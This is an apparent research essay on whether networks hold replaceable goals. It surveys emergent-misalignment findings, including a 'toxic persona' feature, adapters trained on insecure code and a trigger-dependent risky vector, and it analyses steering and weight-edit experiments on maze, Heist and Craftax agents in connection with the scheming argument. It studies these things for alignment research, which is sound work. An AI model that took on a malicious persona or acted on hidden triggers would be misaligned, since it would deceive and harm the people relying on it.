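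Limiting an adapter's rank can change what a model learns. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with a rank-32 adapter and with full fine-tuning. The adapter led to 3.4% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning to 0.3%. They suggest that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn insecure coding as a narrow habit, whereas an adapter relies on a broader change that the network already makes easy. However, the two methods used different learning rates, and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment. Still, a successful adapter shows only that a low-rank change can produce the new behavior, and ordinary training may not make that change.

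### A switch or a persona already learned

These results have two main interpretations. The adapter may have flipped a compact switch that controls the model's disposition. Or the model may have learned many personas (characters it can speak as) from its training text, including malicious ones, and the adapter may have increased the influence of one of them. A switch should act fairly abruptly and affect every kind of question, whereas a change in a persona's influence could be a matter of degree and vary with the context.

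Several studies indicate that the persona existed before fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) decomposed GPT-4o's activations into millions of features and found one for a "toxic persona" that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding this feature to the original model caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. They also caused misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. They suggest that so little information could have such a broad effect because the model already had a suitable representation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text related to such features in open models and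 found stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf extracted a persona subspace from Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, after prompts describing the speaker as either reckless or careful, and used the differences in activations to define the subspace. Adding the reckless part to the unmodified model at five increasing strengths produced misaligned answers 0.0, 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4% of the time. Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random one left it at 27.5%. But removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was training on, so the intervention may have prevented it from representing bad characters at all. Removing the subspace after ordinary fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, which suggests that the fine-tuned model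 could also express the persona in other ways.

Behaviour changes gradually with strength, which fits a weighted persona better than a switch. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported a sharp transition during training, but Rao and colleagues saw a corresponding jump in the adapter's direction only in the first phase of their run. Such jumps did not consistently match changes in behaviour. Even the misaligned models usually give acceptable answers, as the 17% in the table above shows.

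Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to both interpretations. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, they found that a model gave worse answers to questions whose representations in the original model were closer to the training data. The correlation between this distance and a judge's rating of how evil the answer was averaged −0.73. Rewriting training data as code or as advice, without changing its content, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The shared direction also failed to transfer in one case. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time, and removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

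These findings are strong evidence against a universal switch, but weaker evidence against personas. Li and colleagues argue that prompting a model to act evil produces no such relation with distance. Their average correlation for prompting is close to zero, but the correlation is −0.66 in one model and 0.69 in another. A model could also adopt a learned persona more readily in situations that resemble its training. On present evidence, fine-tuning probably gives more weight to personas the model already has, and how much depends on how close the situation is to the training data.

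This resembles the selector between two sets of habits. The model's pretraining supplied the malicious character, and the adapter made it more likely to appear. A persona includes manners and beliefs as well as aims. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found, with 8 models and 13 datasets, that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways. Nadaf tried to separate the disposition to misbehave from the ability to portray a bad character. Removing the part that should have carried only the disposition reduced the portrayal at least as much as the misbehaviour. The test was weak, but its result looks more like Carlsmith's messy goal-directedness than a goal slot with an engine.

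As with persona vectors, the usual tests consist of single answers, which don't show that a model would work towards a goal over many steps.

### Controls for transplanted weights

The most basic control for a graft is to transplant the same number of weights chosen at random. This control can be too weak if the fine-tuning penalised changes, because most weights barely moved and a random graft does almost nothing. A fairer control takes the changes from the real graft and assigns them at random to other weights in the same matrices, which keeps the total size of the edit the same. The Craftax write-up describes neither control.

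Another control is to test each graft on the rewards for unrelated goals. If the weights for killing cows also make the agent gather more coal, they may just have made it more active. A stricter control tests whether the agent stores different goals in the same weights. The tester takes the weights that the cow graft changed and sets them to their values in the agent fine-tuned for coal. If the same weights store whichever goal the agent has, the agent should now gather coal. If the agent has separate reflexes instead, this mixed graft should have little effect, except between goals that share skills.

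Targets that training never rewarded are the most relevant to scheming. In the Craftax study, placing stone on water or lava comes closest, because the ordinary game doesn't specifically reward it. But it helps the agent cross obstacles, so the agent may already have been in the habit of doing it. Fencing in cows with stone would be a harder target if it had never earned a reward or been useful. The tester could then compare how many weights that target needs with how many a familiar one needs. The two targets should be about equally difficult for an agent trained on them from the start.

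### What a limited update can establish

If the grid agent fetches the blue ball everywhere after a few updates in one corner, or after receiving a few hundred transplanted weights, it must already have had most of the abilities the new goal requires. Success also shows that training can reach the new goal through a small change to the weights, which a hand-designed edit doesn't show. But as with the other edits, a selector between learned habits or stronger habits that apply widely would produce the same result. The result would support the scheming argument only if changing the same small set of weights could give the agent several different goals, including one that training had never rewarded.

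The tester can also count how many weights must be transplanted, as with rank-one edits. If performance on the new goal jumps in every kind of room after a few hundred weights and then levels off, the change is compact. If each additional batch of weights fixes the agent's behaviour in only a few more rooms, training probably altered habits one at a time.

When a limited update fails but full fine-tuning works, training may have needed to rebuild the policy. The limit itself could also have caused the failure, since an adapter may be at the wrong layer, or the transplanted weights may depend on others that the tester left out. The training method also matters. With 13 adjustable numbers, Morris and colleagues reached 91% on a set of word problems by reinforcement learning, but only 83% by training the model to imitate worked answers. Before treating a failure as evidence against a goal slot,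 a tester should therefore vary the layer, the rank and the training method, and confirm that the same limits allow retargeting in a network known to have one.

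## Three kinds of edit tried on the same game-playing agents

Researchers tried only one or two kinds of edit on most of the networks described so far, so when a method works on one network and fails on another, the cause may be the networks rather than the method. Two agents that play maze games allow a fairer comparison because researchers tried at least three kinds of edit on each, all of which act on activations. The Craftax study cites the earlier agent as its closest predecessor.

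### The maze agent

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained networks to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Mini and colleagues mainly studied one network, which was trained with the cheese always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. It has 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same filters at every point of a picture. Its input at each step is the whole maze, and it has no memory. When experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes fetches it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

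These mazes have no loops, so many have a single decision square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 such mazes. Mini and colleagues could predict its choice in 82.4% of cases from three distances. One was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, although a planner that counted steps would ignore it. They concluded that the network pursues several goals and that the surroundings determine which one prevails.

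### Copying and overwriting the cheese channels

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at the grids while moving the cheese around and found 11 channels whose positive values track its position.

They first patched these channels with values from other mazes. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, the patch changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place and only the walls differed, it changed the action in 11%. If the channels carried information only about the cheese, this second patch would have changed nothing, so they must also carry a little information about something else. The 40% counts any change of action, whether or not the new action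 led towards the other maze's cheese, so it isn't a success rate for retargeting.

Another measure gave a less striking contrast. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, patching changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues considered the contrast somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese. But the cheese's location matters most at a fork, so averaging over a whole maze dilutes any change there.

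The more famous edit needs no second maze. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of the cheese channels, channel 55, to +5.5 at every step. The mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they multiplied the probabilities of the actions along the shortest path to a target square and took the root that corresponds to the number of steps:

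P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n)

Here πᵢ is the probability of taking the right action at step i. Editing channel 55 alone gave an average P of 0.647 over all squares of 13 × 13 mazes, and setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels gave 0.695. For a target ten steps away, that difference roughly doubles the chance that the mouse walks straight there, from 1.3% to 2.6%. P does not count the times the mouse arrives after a pause or a wrong turn.

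Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so Mini and colleagues inferred that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they hadn't found. A retargeting score uses the real-cheese result as its ceiling, so both edits score below 1. The researchers removed the cheese from the maze for these measurements to reduce noise. The averages therefore show how well a location written into the network attracts the mouse when no cheese is in view, but not how often the mouse would choose that location over real cheese elsewhere.

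The edits worked best for squares near the route from the mouse's starting point at the bottom left to the top-right corner. In a comment on Mini and colleagues' first post about the agent, Alex Turner, who supervised the project, guessed that retargeting succeeds about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. Likewise, when the donor maze for a patch had its cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right. The mouse also tends to ignore real cheese far from the corner, so this weakness doesn't show that the edit is faulty.

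### Vectors that work in only one direction

Mini and colleagues also built two steering vectors at the same layer. One, the cheese vector, is the difference between activations with and without cheese in a given maze, computed with the mouse at its starting square. Subtracting it at every later square made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese across 100 mazes, while adding it had no effect. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, so the cheese vector's effect didn't come just from disturbing the activations.

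The top-right vector is the network's activations on a maze altered so that an open path leads further up into the corner, minus its activations on the original maze. (The formula in the paper's main text reverses this order, but the appendix gives it as here.) Adding the vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it changed almost nothing. Turner, writing about this vector separately, could not explain the result.

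The asymmetry counts against the idea that this layer has a slot holding either "cheese" or "corner". If it did, subtracting the top-right vector or adding the cheese vector should have made some mice go to the cheese instead of the corner. There was room for such a change, since the mouse misses the cheese in more than a quarter of mazes with a decision square. The asymmetry also counts against a slot that holds a strength for each goal, because reducing the strength of the corner goal should have made the mouse less likely to go there.

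Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested an explanation for the cheese vector. Subtracting it may hide the cheese from the network at one spot, and adding it may do nothing because the network can already see the cheese perfectly well. The same idea could explain the top-right vector. Suppose each vector encodes a feature of the maze, which has the value 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and later layers treat anything above 1 as 1 and anything below 0 as 0:

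| Feature | Before the edit | After adding the vector | After subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese at this spot | 1 | 2, treated as 1 | 0 |
| Open path into the corner | 0 | 1 | −1, treated as 0 |

Only subtracting the first vector and adding the second change anything, which matches what the researchers found. The lower limit could come from the block after the edited layer, which begins by setting negative values to zero, although a connection that bypasses this step also carries the negative values forward. The upper limit is an assumption, but one of Turner's examples fits it. In that maze, adding half the top-right vector had a minor effect and adding the whole vector had a strong one, while adding five or ten times the vector had little further effect. At twenty times, the mouse became more likely to go down or left.

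If this explanation is right, adding the cheese vector in a maze without cheese should attract the mouse to the empty spot, and subtracting the top-right vector in a maze with an open path to the corner should weaken the mouse's attraction to the corner. The channel edits give some support to the first prediction, since a positive value in channel 55 attracts the mouse when there is no cheese.

If the explanation is right, we would expect this asymmetry from vectors that change what the network perceives. The asymmetry is evidence against reading either vector as a change of goal, but it doesn't rule out a goal slot elsewhere in the network. When running such a test, it helps to try both signs of a vector, both with the feature present and with it absent.

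### Whether the maze edits changed a goal

The vectors' effects in new mazes are stronger evidence. A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its position in the first. A mouse that had stopped wanting cheese would ignore it everywhere. Mini and colleagues had in effect run the test with two layouts, and the edit behaved like a changed belief about what is at a particular place. In some mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse act exactly as if the maze had no cheese. In at least one other it did not, so Mini and colleagues regard "hides the cheese" as a good approximation but not a complete explanation.

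The top-right vector transfers more widely, which makes it the better candidate for a goal. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network represents how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises that priority. But when Turner added the vector from a small maze in a larger one, the mouse went to the middle. Small mazes have padding around them, so their top-right corner is nearer the middle of the image. The vector may therefore encode a location in the image rather than the goal of reaching the corner.

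The network may not have a single aim of reaching the corner. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* tested the same network in an arena with no walls and no cheese. The mouse favoured the top right only near the edges and corners, and showed no clear preference in the middle. This result calls for some caution because an arena without walls is unlike anything in the network's training. By contrast, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) describes a maze-solving network that consistently moved towards the top right even without an explicit goal.

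Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects. This surprised Mini and colleagues, who had thought the two might interfere. Combining goals is one of the stricter tests of whether a network stores its goal separately, but this was an easy version because both edits favour the corner over the cheese. The mouse never had to pursue two aims that led in different directions.

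A commenter on the first post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it could just encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Grietzer replied that the various cheese channels seem to start different computations, each encouraging the mouse to seek cheese under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affects only some parts of the maze. Turner replied that changing where the mouse thinks the cheese is counts as retargeting its motivation. On this view, any motivation consists of simple operations that don't look like motivation when examined one at a time.

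The commenter agreed that motivations must be made of simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. To make such an agent put red balls in a blue basket, one would have to work out which false beliefs would lead it to do so, and that may not be reliably possible when its plans are complicated. Turner accepted this, and said the main attraction of the work was learning how training forms motivations.

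The commenter's reading fits the evidence better, at least if "goal" means what it means in the scheming argument. Of the four demands, the channel edit meets pursuit of the new target quite well for squares near the usual route. It also preserves the mouse's skill, since the mouse still finds its way between the walls. Later layers use the location written by the edit much as they use the cheese's real location, which is good evidence of downstream use. But the edit fails the demand that beliefs stay the same, because it changes the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. If someone moved the real cheese, the edited activation would still mark the same place.

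Grietzer's observation still matters because it concerns how the rest of the network uses this belief. In *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, probes in most layers detected perfectly whether an otherwise empty arena contained cheese, yet the cheese changed the mouse's behaviour only when it was fairly close. Using the belief only in certain circumstances is closer to goal reductionism than to an engine that pursues whatever goal is in the slot.

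*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* supports the same conclusion with a study of the network's last convolutional layer. It found that the total activation of channel 121 was high when the route to the cheese led up. In mazes like those in training, a high value almost always meant that the cheese was in that direction. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of the mazes where the value was high, and usually missed the cheese. Modifying this one channel raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found cheese at the bottom right from 40% to 52%, over 1,000 mazes. The post's hypothesis is that many components each favor an action and the last layers add up their contributions. If so, the apparent choice between two goals results from that sum, and the winning goal isn't stored in any single place.

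Mini and colleagues call the network's goals "redundant", "distributed" and "retargetable". The first two descriptions are well supported. The third is true of where the mouse goes, but nobody made this mouse seek anything other than cheese or the corner, and its training never required that ability. A better test would need a network trained to fetch either of two objects on instruction, so that the object and its location could vary independently.

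### The Heist agent

The second agent comes closer to that, because its game has several things to fetch. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent trained on the game Heist, where it must collect up to three keys to open locks before it can reach a gem. The keys always come in the order blue, green, red. The network has 5 convolutional layers and mastered the game after about 800 million steps.

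Most of the thesis's tests used a cross-shaped maze with no locks and with the gem and the three keys each in a separate arm. Keys are useless there, yet the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. An agent that collected keys only to reach the gem would have gone straight to the gem. The agent seems instead to follow a learned sequence, or to pursue the keys as goals in themselves.

The author expected to find some channels for blue keys and others for green ones, as one might hope for in a network with a replaceable target. He or she compared activations along the same walk with different objects at the end. The same channels were active in every case, but at different levels. The average activations for different objects were strongly correlated in layers conv3a (0.956) and conv4a (0.931).

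This suggested a very crude edit, which was to add the same number to every activation in a layer. It turned out to redirect the agent well:

| Layer | Number added | Object taken | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2% |
| conv1a | Best value found | Gem | 50% |

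Vectors meant to steer the agent towards or away from a particular object, like those in the maze study, were far less effective. However, nobody can tell in advance which object a given offset will favour. The author found the offsets by trying many values, and an increase favours the green key in one layer and the red key in another. With enough layers and values, some will favour almost any object, so the best result for each object needs checking on new runs.

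The author also tried writing a high value at a single point in a single channel, in a maze with all four objects at the ends of different arms. This could draw the agent to that point, and different ranges of values worked for different objects. However, most of the values that worked were above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so the author doesn't treat them as reproducing what the network normally does. Results were much the same with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to find more readable components, which decomposed the activations into four times as many features. These features didn't specialise in particular objects either.

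### Why the offset works

Across whole episodes, activations in many channels were strongly negative over the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected a key, the values around it jumped towards zero. In one channel of conv4a, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive number to a layer therefore makes its activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the agent should be seeking the green one.

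The sizes fit this account reasonably well. An offset of +4.8 is about 40% of this channel's rise in an ordinary episode, so it isn't abnormally large for the channel, although normal progress doesn't shift every channel at every point by the same amount. In conv2a, the objects also appear in the expected order, with the red key at +0.30 and the gem becoming more common at +0.40.

The negative offset in conv4a does not fit this explanation. Subtracting 5.8 at the start of an episode would take the channel's average to about −18, as if the game were at a stage before the beginning, when the agent would have no reason to go for the red key. The author suggests that the signal may somehow wrap around, but is unsure. Perhaps this edit just disrupts the agent's usual preference, which would also explain why it succeeded in only about half the runs.

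Setting activations to zero gave the clearest result. In the cross-shaped maze, the author held the activations at zero in three of the four regions, and the agent went to the remaining one every time. Zero is a normal value for these activations, and the agent could still walk anywhere. When the author shuffled the objects between the arms, the agent avoided the zeroed regions whatever they contained. Editing 13 of a layer's 32 channels was enough to steer the agent in every trial, and leaving out one of the 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

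The post describes the negative values in two ways, as marking regions of interest and as suppressing objectives the agent should leave for later. The zeroing experiment supports only the first description. If negative values suppressed an objective, zeroing them should have attracted the agent to it, but the agent stayed away.

### A goal, a place or a stage

The zeroing edit is the Heist counterpart of hiding the cheese, and it changes the agent's belief about places. Blanking three arms is much like emptying them, so the agent needs no new goal to fetch the one object left. The edit applies to a region rather than an object, so in the test with two layouts it would send the agent to the same arm even after the green key had moved to another.

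The offset can favour one kind of object wherever that object lies. When the positions of the objects in the cross-shaped maze were randomised, the agent still found the green key 94% of the time, so the offset passes a test that the cheese vector failed. It also leaves the agent's skill largely intact, although at the most extreme offsets the agent more often collects nothing.

The author interprets this as a change in which goal the network selects. Probes for the current target were up to 99.3% accurate in the convolutional layers, while probes for the direction of movement were most accurate later in the network, at 67.3%. The author thinks the network first identifies its goal and then computes how to reach it, so edits to the convolutional layers take effect before the network computes a direction. As in Craftax, though, accurate probes are weak evidence of a stored goal, because the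 current target can be inferred from which keys remain in the picture and the fixed order in which they are collected.

The probes would also have been a poor guide to where to edit. A probe on the whole of conv1a identified the target only 20% of the time, yet editing that layer gave the best control over the gem. Several individual channels in the layer detected particular objects with more than 90% accuracy. The whole-layer probe could have used those channels, so it probably scored low because it was badly fitted, not because the layer lacked the information.

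The most likely explanation of the green-key result is that the offset moved the agent along a sequence it had already learned. In the formula a(t) = F(g, b(t)), the stage of the game belongs to b, because the stage reflects which keys the agent has collected. An agent that wrongly registers the blue key as collected will go for the green one without any change in its overall goal. If we call the current key the goal instead, the stage works like the selector between sets of habits, but it can select only objects that training has already put in the sequence. The author also cautions that the offset may act through a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses to choose a target. Most of the results come from a single saved version of one small network.

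An ordinary Heist level could distinguish the two readings. The experimenter would place the green key behind the blue lock, leave the blue key in the open and add 4.8 to conv4a from the start. If the edit makes the agent register the blue key as already collected, the agent should walk up to the locked door and get stuck. If the edit makes the green key the agent's goal and leaves its ability to handle locks intact, the agent should fetch the blue key, open the door, take the green key and then ignore the red one.

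## Combining the results of several interventions

Trying several edits on one network, as researchers did with the maze and Heist agents, gives more evidence than a single edit only if the edits really differ. Some edits have different names but change the activations in exactly the same way, so if one works, the others must too.

### When two methods are the same edit

Suppose a layer turns its input x into activations h = Wx + b, where b is the bias, a list of fixed numbers that the layer always adds. Adding a steering vector αv gives

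h′ = Wx + (b + αv)

Adding a constant steering vector at every token is therefore equivalent to changing the layer's bias, which is also added at every token. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to put vectors, LoRA adapters and local weight edits into one formula. In layers without a bias, the vector has no exact equivalent, because a weight matrix alone can't absorb a constant offset, as *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) notes.

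A rank-one weight edit replaces W with W + ukᵀ, where k is the key, and the activations become

h′ = Wx + b + (k·x)u

The weight edit adds the vector u, scaled by k·x, which measures how well the input x matches the key k. If k·x is the same for every input, the edit is equivalent to adding a constant steering vector.

Suppose a swap changes the target to blue using fixed averages, h′ = h + P(μ_new − μ_old). It adds P(μ_blue − μ_red) when the current target is red, P(μ_blue − μ_green) when it is green, and nothing when it is already blue. The swap is therefore a steering vector that depends on the current target.

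The small perceptron that illustrated the ROME formula returns (3, 0) for a red lamp and (0, 3) for a blue one. All three edits can retarget it from red to blue:

| Edit | Output under a red lamp | Output under a blue lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Steering vector (−3, 3) | (0, 3) | (−3, 6) |
| Rank-one weight edit | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Swap of the current target for blue | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |

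Under a red lamp, the added vector, the weight edit and the swap produce identical activations, so the later layers process them identically. If a tester reports that each edit sent this agent to the blue ball, those findings count as one result. Only the runs with a blue lamp, where the vector overshoots, could distinguish the edits.

Some swaps overwrite the target with a fixed value instead of shifting it. This also amounts to a weight edit, since

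h′ = h + P(μ_blue − h) = (I − P)h + Pμ_blue

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Substituting Wx + b for h gives a layer with weights (I − P)W and bias (I − P)b + Pμ_blue. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, state the general condition: a neighbouring linear layer can absorb an edit exactly if the edit multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. They also point out that this fails in the residual stream, because part of the stream bypasses the layer through a skip connection that has no weights. If "red" had entered the stream at an earlier layer, it would survive the weight version of this swap.

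Even edits that aren't identical can produce similar results for reasons unrelated to where the network stores its goal. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of added vectors, LoRA adapters and local weight edits in two language models. For all three, the preference for a target concept rose roughly in proportion to the strength and then levelled off, while the models were best able to give sensible answers near zero strength. All three add something to the same activations, so we would expect similar curves whether or not the network stores the concept there.

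### What a conversion keeps and loses

Conversions between vectors and weights are usually approximate, because a weight edit can respond to its input and a constant vector can't. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn LoRA adapters into vectors. They calculate how fast the activations change as an adapter's strength rises from zero, then average that rate over a set of examples. One source of error is that the activations may not change in proportion to the strength. The other is the averaging itself, and they prove that its mean squared error is at most

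L²Q²/2

where L is the largest distance between two inputs and Q is the fastest rate at which the adapter's effect varies with the input. An adapter that does much the same thing everywhere therefore converts well. One that responds to a particular cue may not.

Zhu and Khalili found that averaging a steering vector can make it less effective. They steered Llama-2-7B towards truthful answers with a vector recalculated from each activation, then replaced it with its average. A score combining truthfulness and informativeness fell from 20.4% to 13.5%. But an ordinary difference-of-means vector, which is also constant, scored 18.8%, so a poor choice of constant vector caused much of the drop.

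How well a vector reproduces fine-tuning varies between studies. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a single vector extracted from an adapter's effects captured all of the fine-tuned behaviour. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, similar vectors matched the adapter in early layers but were less consistent and generalised less well. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) had the least success. A rank-one adapter recovered 73 to 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning, but steering with its direction had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal size of the activations, and the results were inconclusive. Much of the adapter's benefit presumably came from varying its output with the input.

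A good vector may exist even if a conversion fails. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained vectors directly on mathematics and came close to full fine-tuning for nearly every combination of model and dataset, and LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps. But finding a good vector doesn't show that the network normally uses that direction. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations* trained vectors for the same task from different random starts, and they all worked but pointed in quite different directions.

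Researchers trained a fixed vector that made a model choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The vector was the same in every run, so the rest of the network must have made the behaviour depend on the trigger. If an agent behaves flexibly after an edit, a tester therefore can't infer that the edit itself supplied any of that flexibility.

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts in the other direction, turning a vector v into rank-one edits of individual attention heads and neurons. Each edit writes along v with key Wᵀv, so it acts most strongly on inputs for which the component was already writing along v. This keeps the vector's direction but changes when and where it acts. With performance on other tasks held equal, the edits beat the best steering method by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness. They would be a poor way to retarget the grid agent,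 though, because they only amplify or suppress what each component already does. If v pointed from red to blue, amplifying a component that wrote "red" under a red lamp would make it write "red" more strongly.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, start from an instruction. Changes to a transformer's weights can reproduce a prompt's effect exactly, but each token needs a different change, so they fitted one fixed change to many examples. They then tested Gemma 3 1B without the instruction:

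| Task | With the instruction | With the weight change instead |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying a list of numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

The edited model could also look up words in an invented dictionary of 32 entries with 91% accuracy, but it did much worse when the question had a different form from the examples. Part of the fitted change is the average difference between activations with and without the instruction, which is an ordinary steering vector. So if the steering vector and the weight change both work in a test of goals, the weight change adds little further evidence.

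Weight edits and steering also differ in which part of a block's output they can change. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a block that outputs x + F(x), where x is the block's input and F(x) is its perceptron's contribution. Fine-tuning the perceptron changes only F(x), whereas steering after the block changes the sum. If x already contains "red", an activation edit after the block can erase it, but a weight edit in that block can remove it only if the perceptron can compute something that cancels it. In practice the difference may be small, since the paper's trained steering, which varied with the activations, came within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average.

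### Reading mixed results

Different methods often disagree about the same network. Both goal realism and goal reductionism can accommodate most of the combinations, and so can a more mundane third account:

| Result | Under goal realism | Under goal reductionism | Third account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vector works but a natural-scale swap fails | Other copies of the target remain, and only a large vector outweighs them | A large push tips many habits the same way | The vector directly favours certain outputs |
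| Wide patches work and narrow ones fail | The target has several copies | The wide patch imports all the donor's active habits | The narrow patches were in the wrong place, or the wide one copied a finished plan |
| Weight edits work but activation edits fail | The weights fix the target, and no activation varies with it | Training strengthened many separate habits | The experimenter chose a poor vector, or the edit has to respond to the input |
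| A swap works and passes the downstream-use test | Later computation reads the target from the edited subspace | The subspace selects between learned sets of habits | The edit changed a belief that later computation also uses |

When a vector works only at a large size, as in the lexical-task experiment, the tester can check for multiple copies of the target by making natural-sized edits at several layers and positions together. If the agent then switches to the blue ball, it had several copies and the single swap missed some of them. The tester can check for output bias with a mirror-image layout, where the blue ball is on the right. A vector that simply favours turning left will still do so there. The lexical experiment made a similar check by reassigning the labels, and its result favoured output bias.

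The contrast between wide and narrow patches is clearest in the robot policy π0.5. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) replaced the activations for the goal word in an instruction with those for a different word in another instruction, leaving the text unchanged. The robot then carried out the other task, but only if the patch was applied in an early enough layer. The patch worked up to layer 6 when the two instructions differed in where the object was, and up to layer 2 when they differed in which object to fetch. Patching the whole instruction hardly extended this range, but patching the camera tokens as well extended it to layer 13.

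Someone who patched only the goal word at layer 10 would have concluded that the goal couldn't be replaced. More probably, the information had moved from the instruction into the tokens that represent the scene. That would explain why the narrow patches failed, but it doesn't show that the late camera tokens hold a goal. The donor activations came from the same camera frame, so the wide patch may have transferred the target's location instead of the goal of fetching the dressing. Using a donor with the objects in other positions would distinguish these two possibilities.

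The early edits are better, though still modest, evidence of a replaceable target. Adding the average difference between the two goal words redirected the robot in 5 to 9 of 10 runs at its natural size and 8 to 10 at twice that size, while random vectors of the same length never did. Removing the features for the old goal word rarely made the robot do the new task, so the edit had to supply the new goal. But editing a word's representation just after the model reads it is close to changing the instruction itself. It shows that the rest of the network can follow either instruction, which the unedited robot had already demonstrated.

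Transplanting weights into the Craftax agent changed what it pursued, but adding steering vectors did not. The comparison was uneven because the vectors came from linear probes, while the weights came from further training on each new reward. A fairer test would subtract the original agent's activations from the fine-tuned agent's on the same observations and use the average difference as the steering vector. If that vector redirects the original agent, the probes had supplied bad directions. If the average fails but adding each observation's own difference works, the change has to vary with the situation. That would fit reductionism better, although a target combined with a map would also produce a change that varies.

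Only the last row of the table rules out output bias, because output bias would fail the downstream-use test. Shih and colleagues provide the example to follow, although they edited a stored state rather than a goal. In the D8 version of their task, the edited state still determined about 86% of the model's answers at each of the next three steps. The effect was less persistent in Q8. In a similar test of a goal, the tester would still have to rule out the possibility that the edit changed a belief or a selector between learned habits.

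### A worked example with probabilities

Suppose a tester is choosing between two hypotheses about the grid agent: it stores its target separately, or it runs entirely on habits. The tester gets three results and, before looking at them, had written down how probable each would be under each hypothesis. These numbers are invented:

| Result | If the target is separate | If there are only habits | Ratio |
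|---|---|---|---|
| A steering vector redirects the agent | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| A swap redirects it and passes the downstream-use test | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |
| A full patch at one layer fails | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 |

If the results are independent under each hypothesis, Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds by all three ratios:

1.33 × 10 × 0.625 ≈ 8.3

If we start from even odds, these results together raise the probability that the target is stored separately to 89%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the swap. The vector's success is weak evidence because adding a vector would often work even on an agent that only has habits. The failed patch lowers the probability only slightly, since it covered one layer, which may easily have been the wrong one.

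The results are unlikely to be independent, however. With dependence, each probability has to take account of the earlier results:

P(A, B, C | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | A, H) × P(C | A, B, H)

Let A be the swap, with its ratio of 10. Once the swap has worked, a vector built from the same averages will almost certainly work too, since the two add nearly the same thing under a red lamp. If the vector's chance of success is now 0.95 under both hypotheses, its ratio falls to 1 and the total falls to 6.25.

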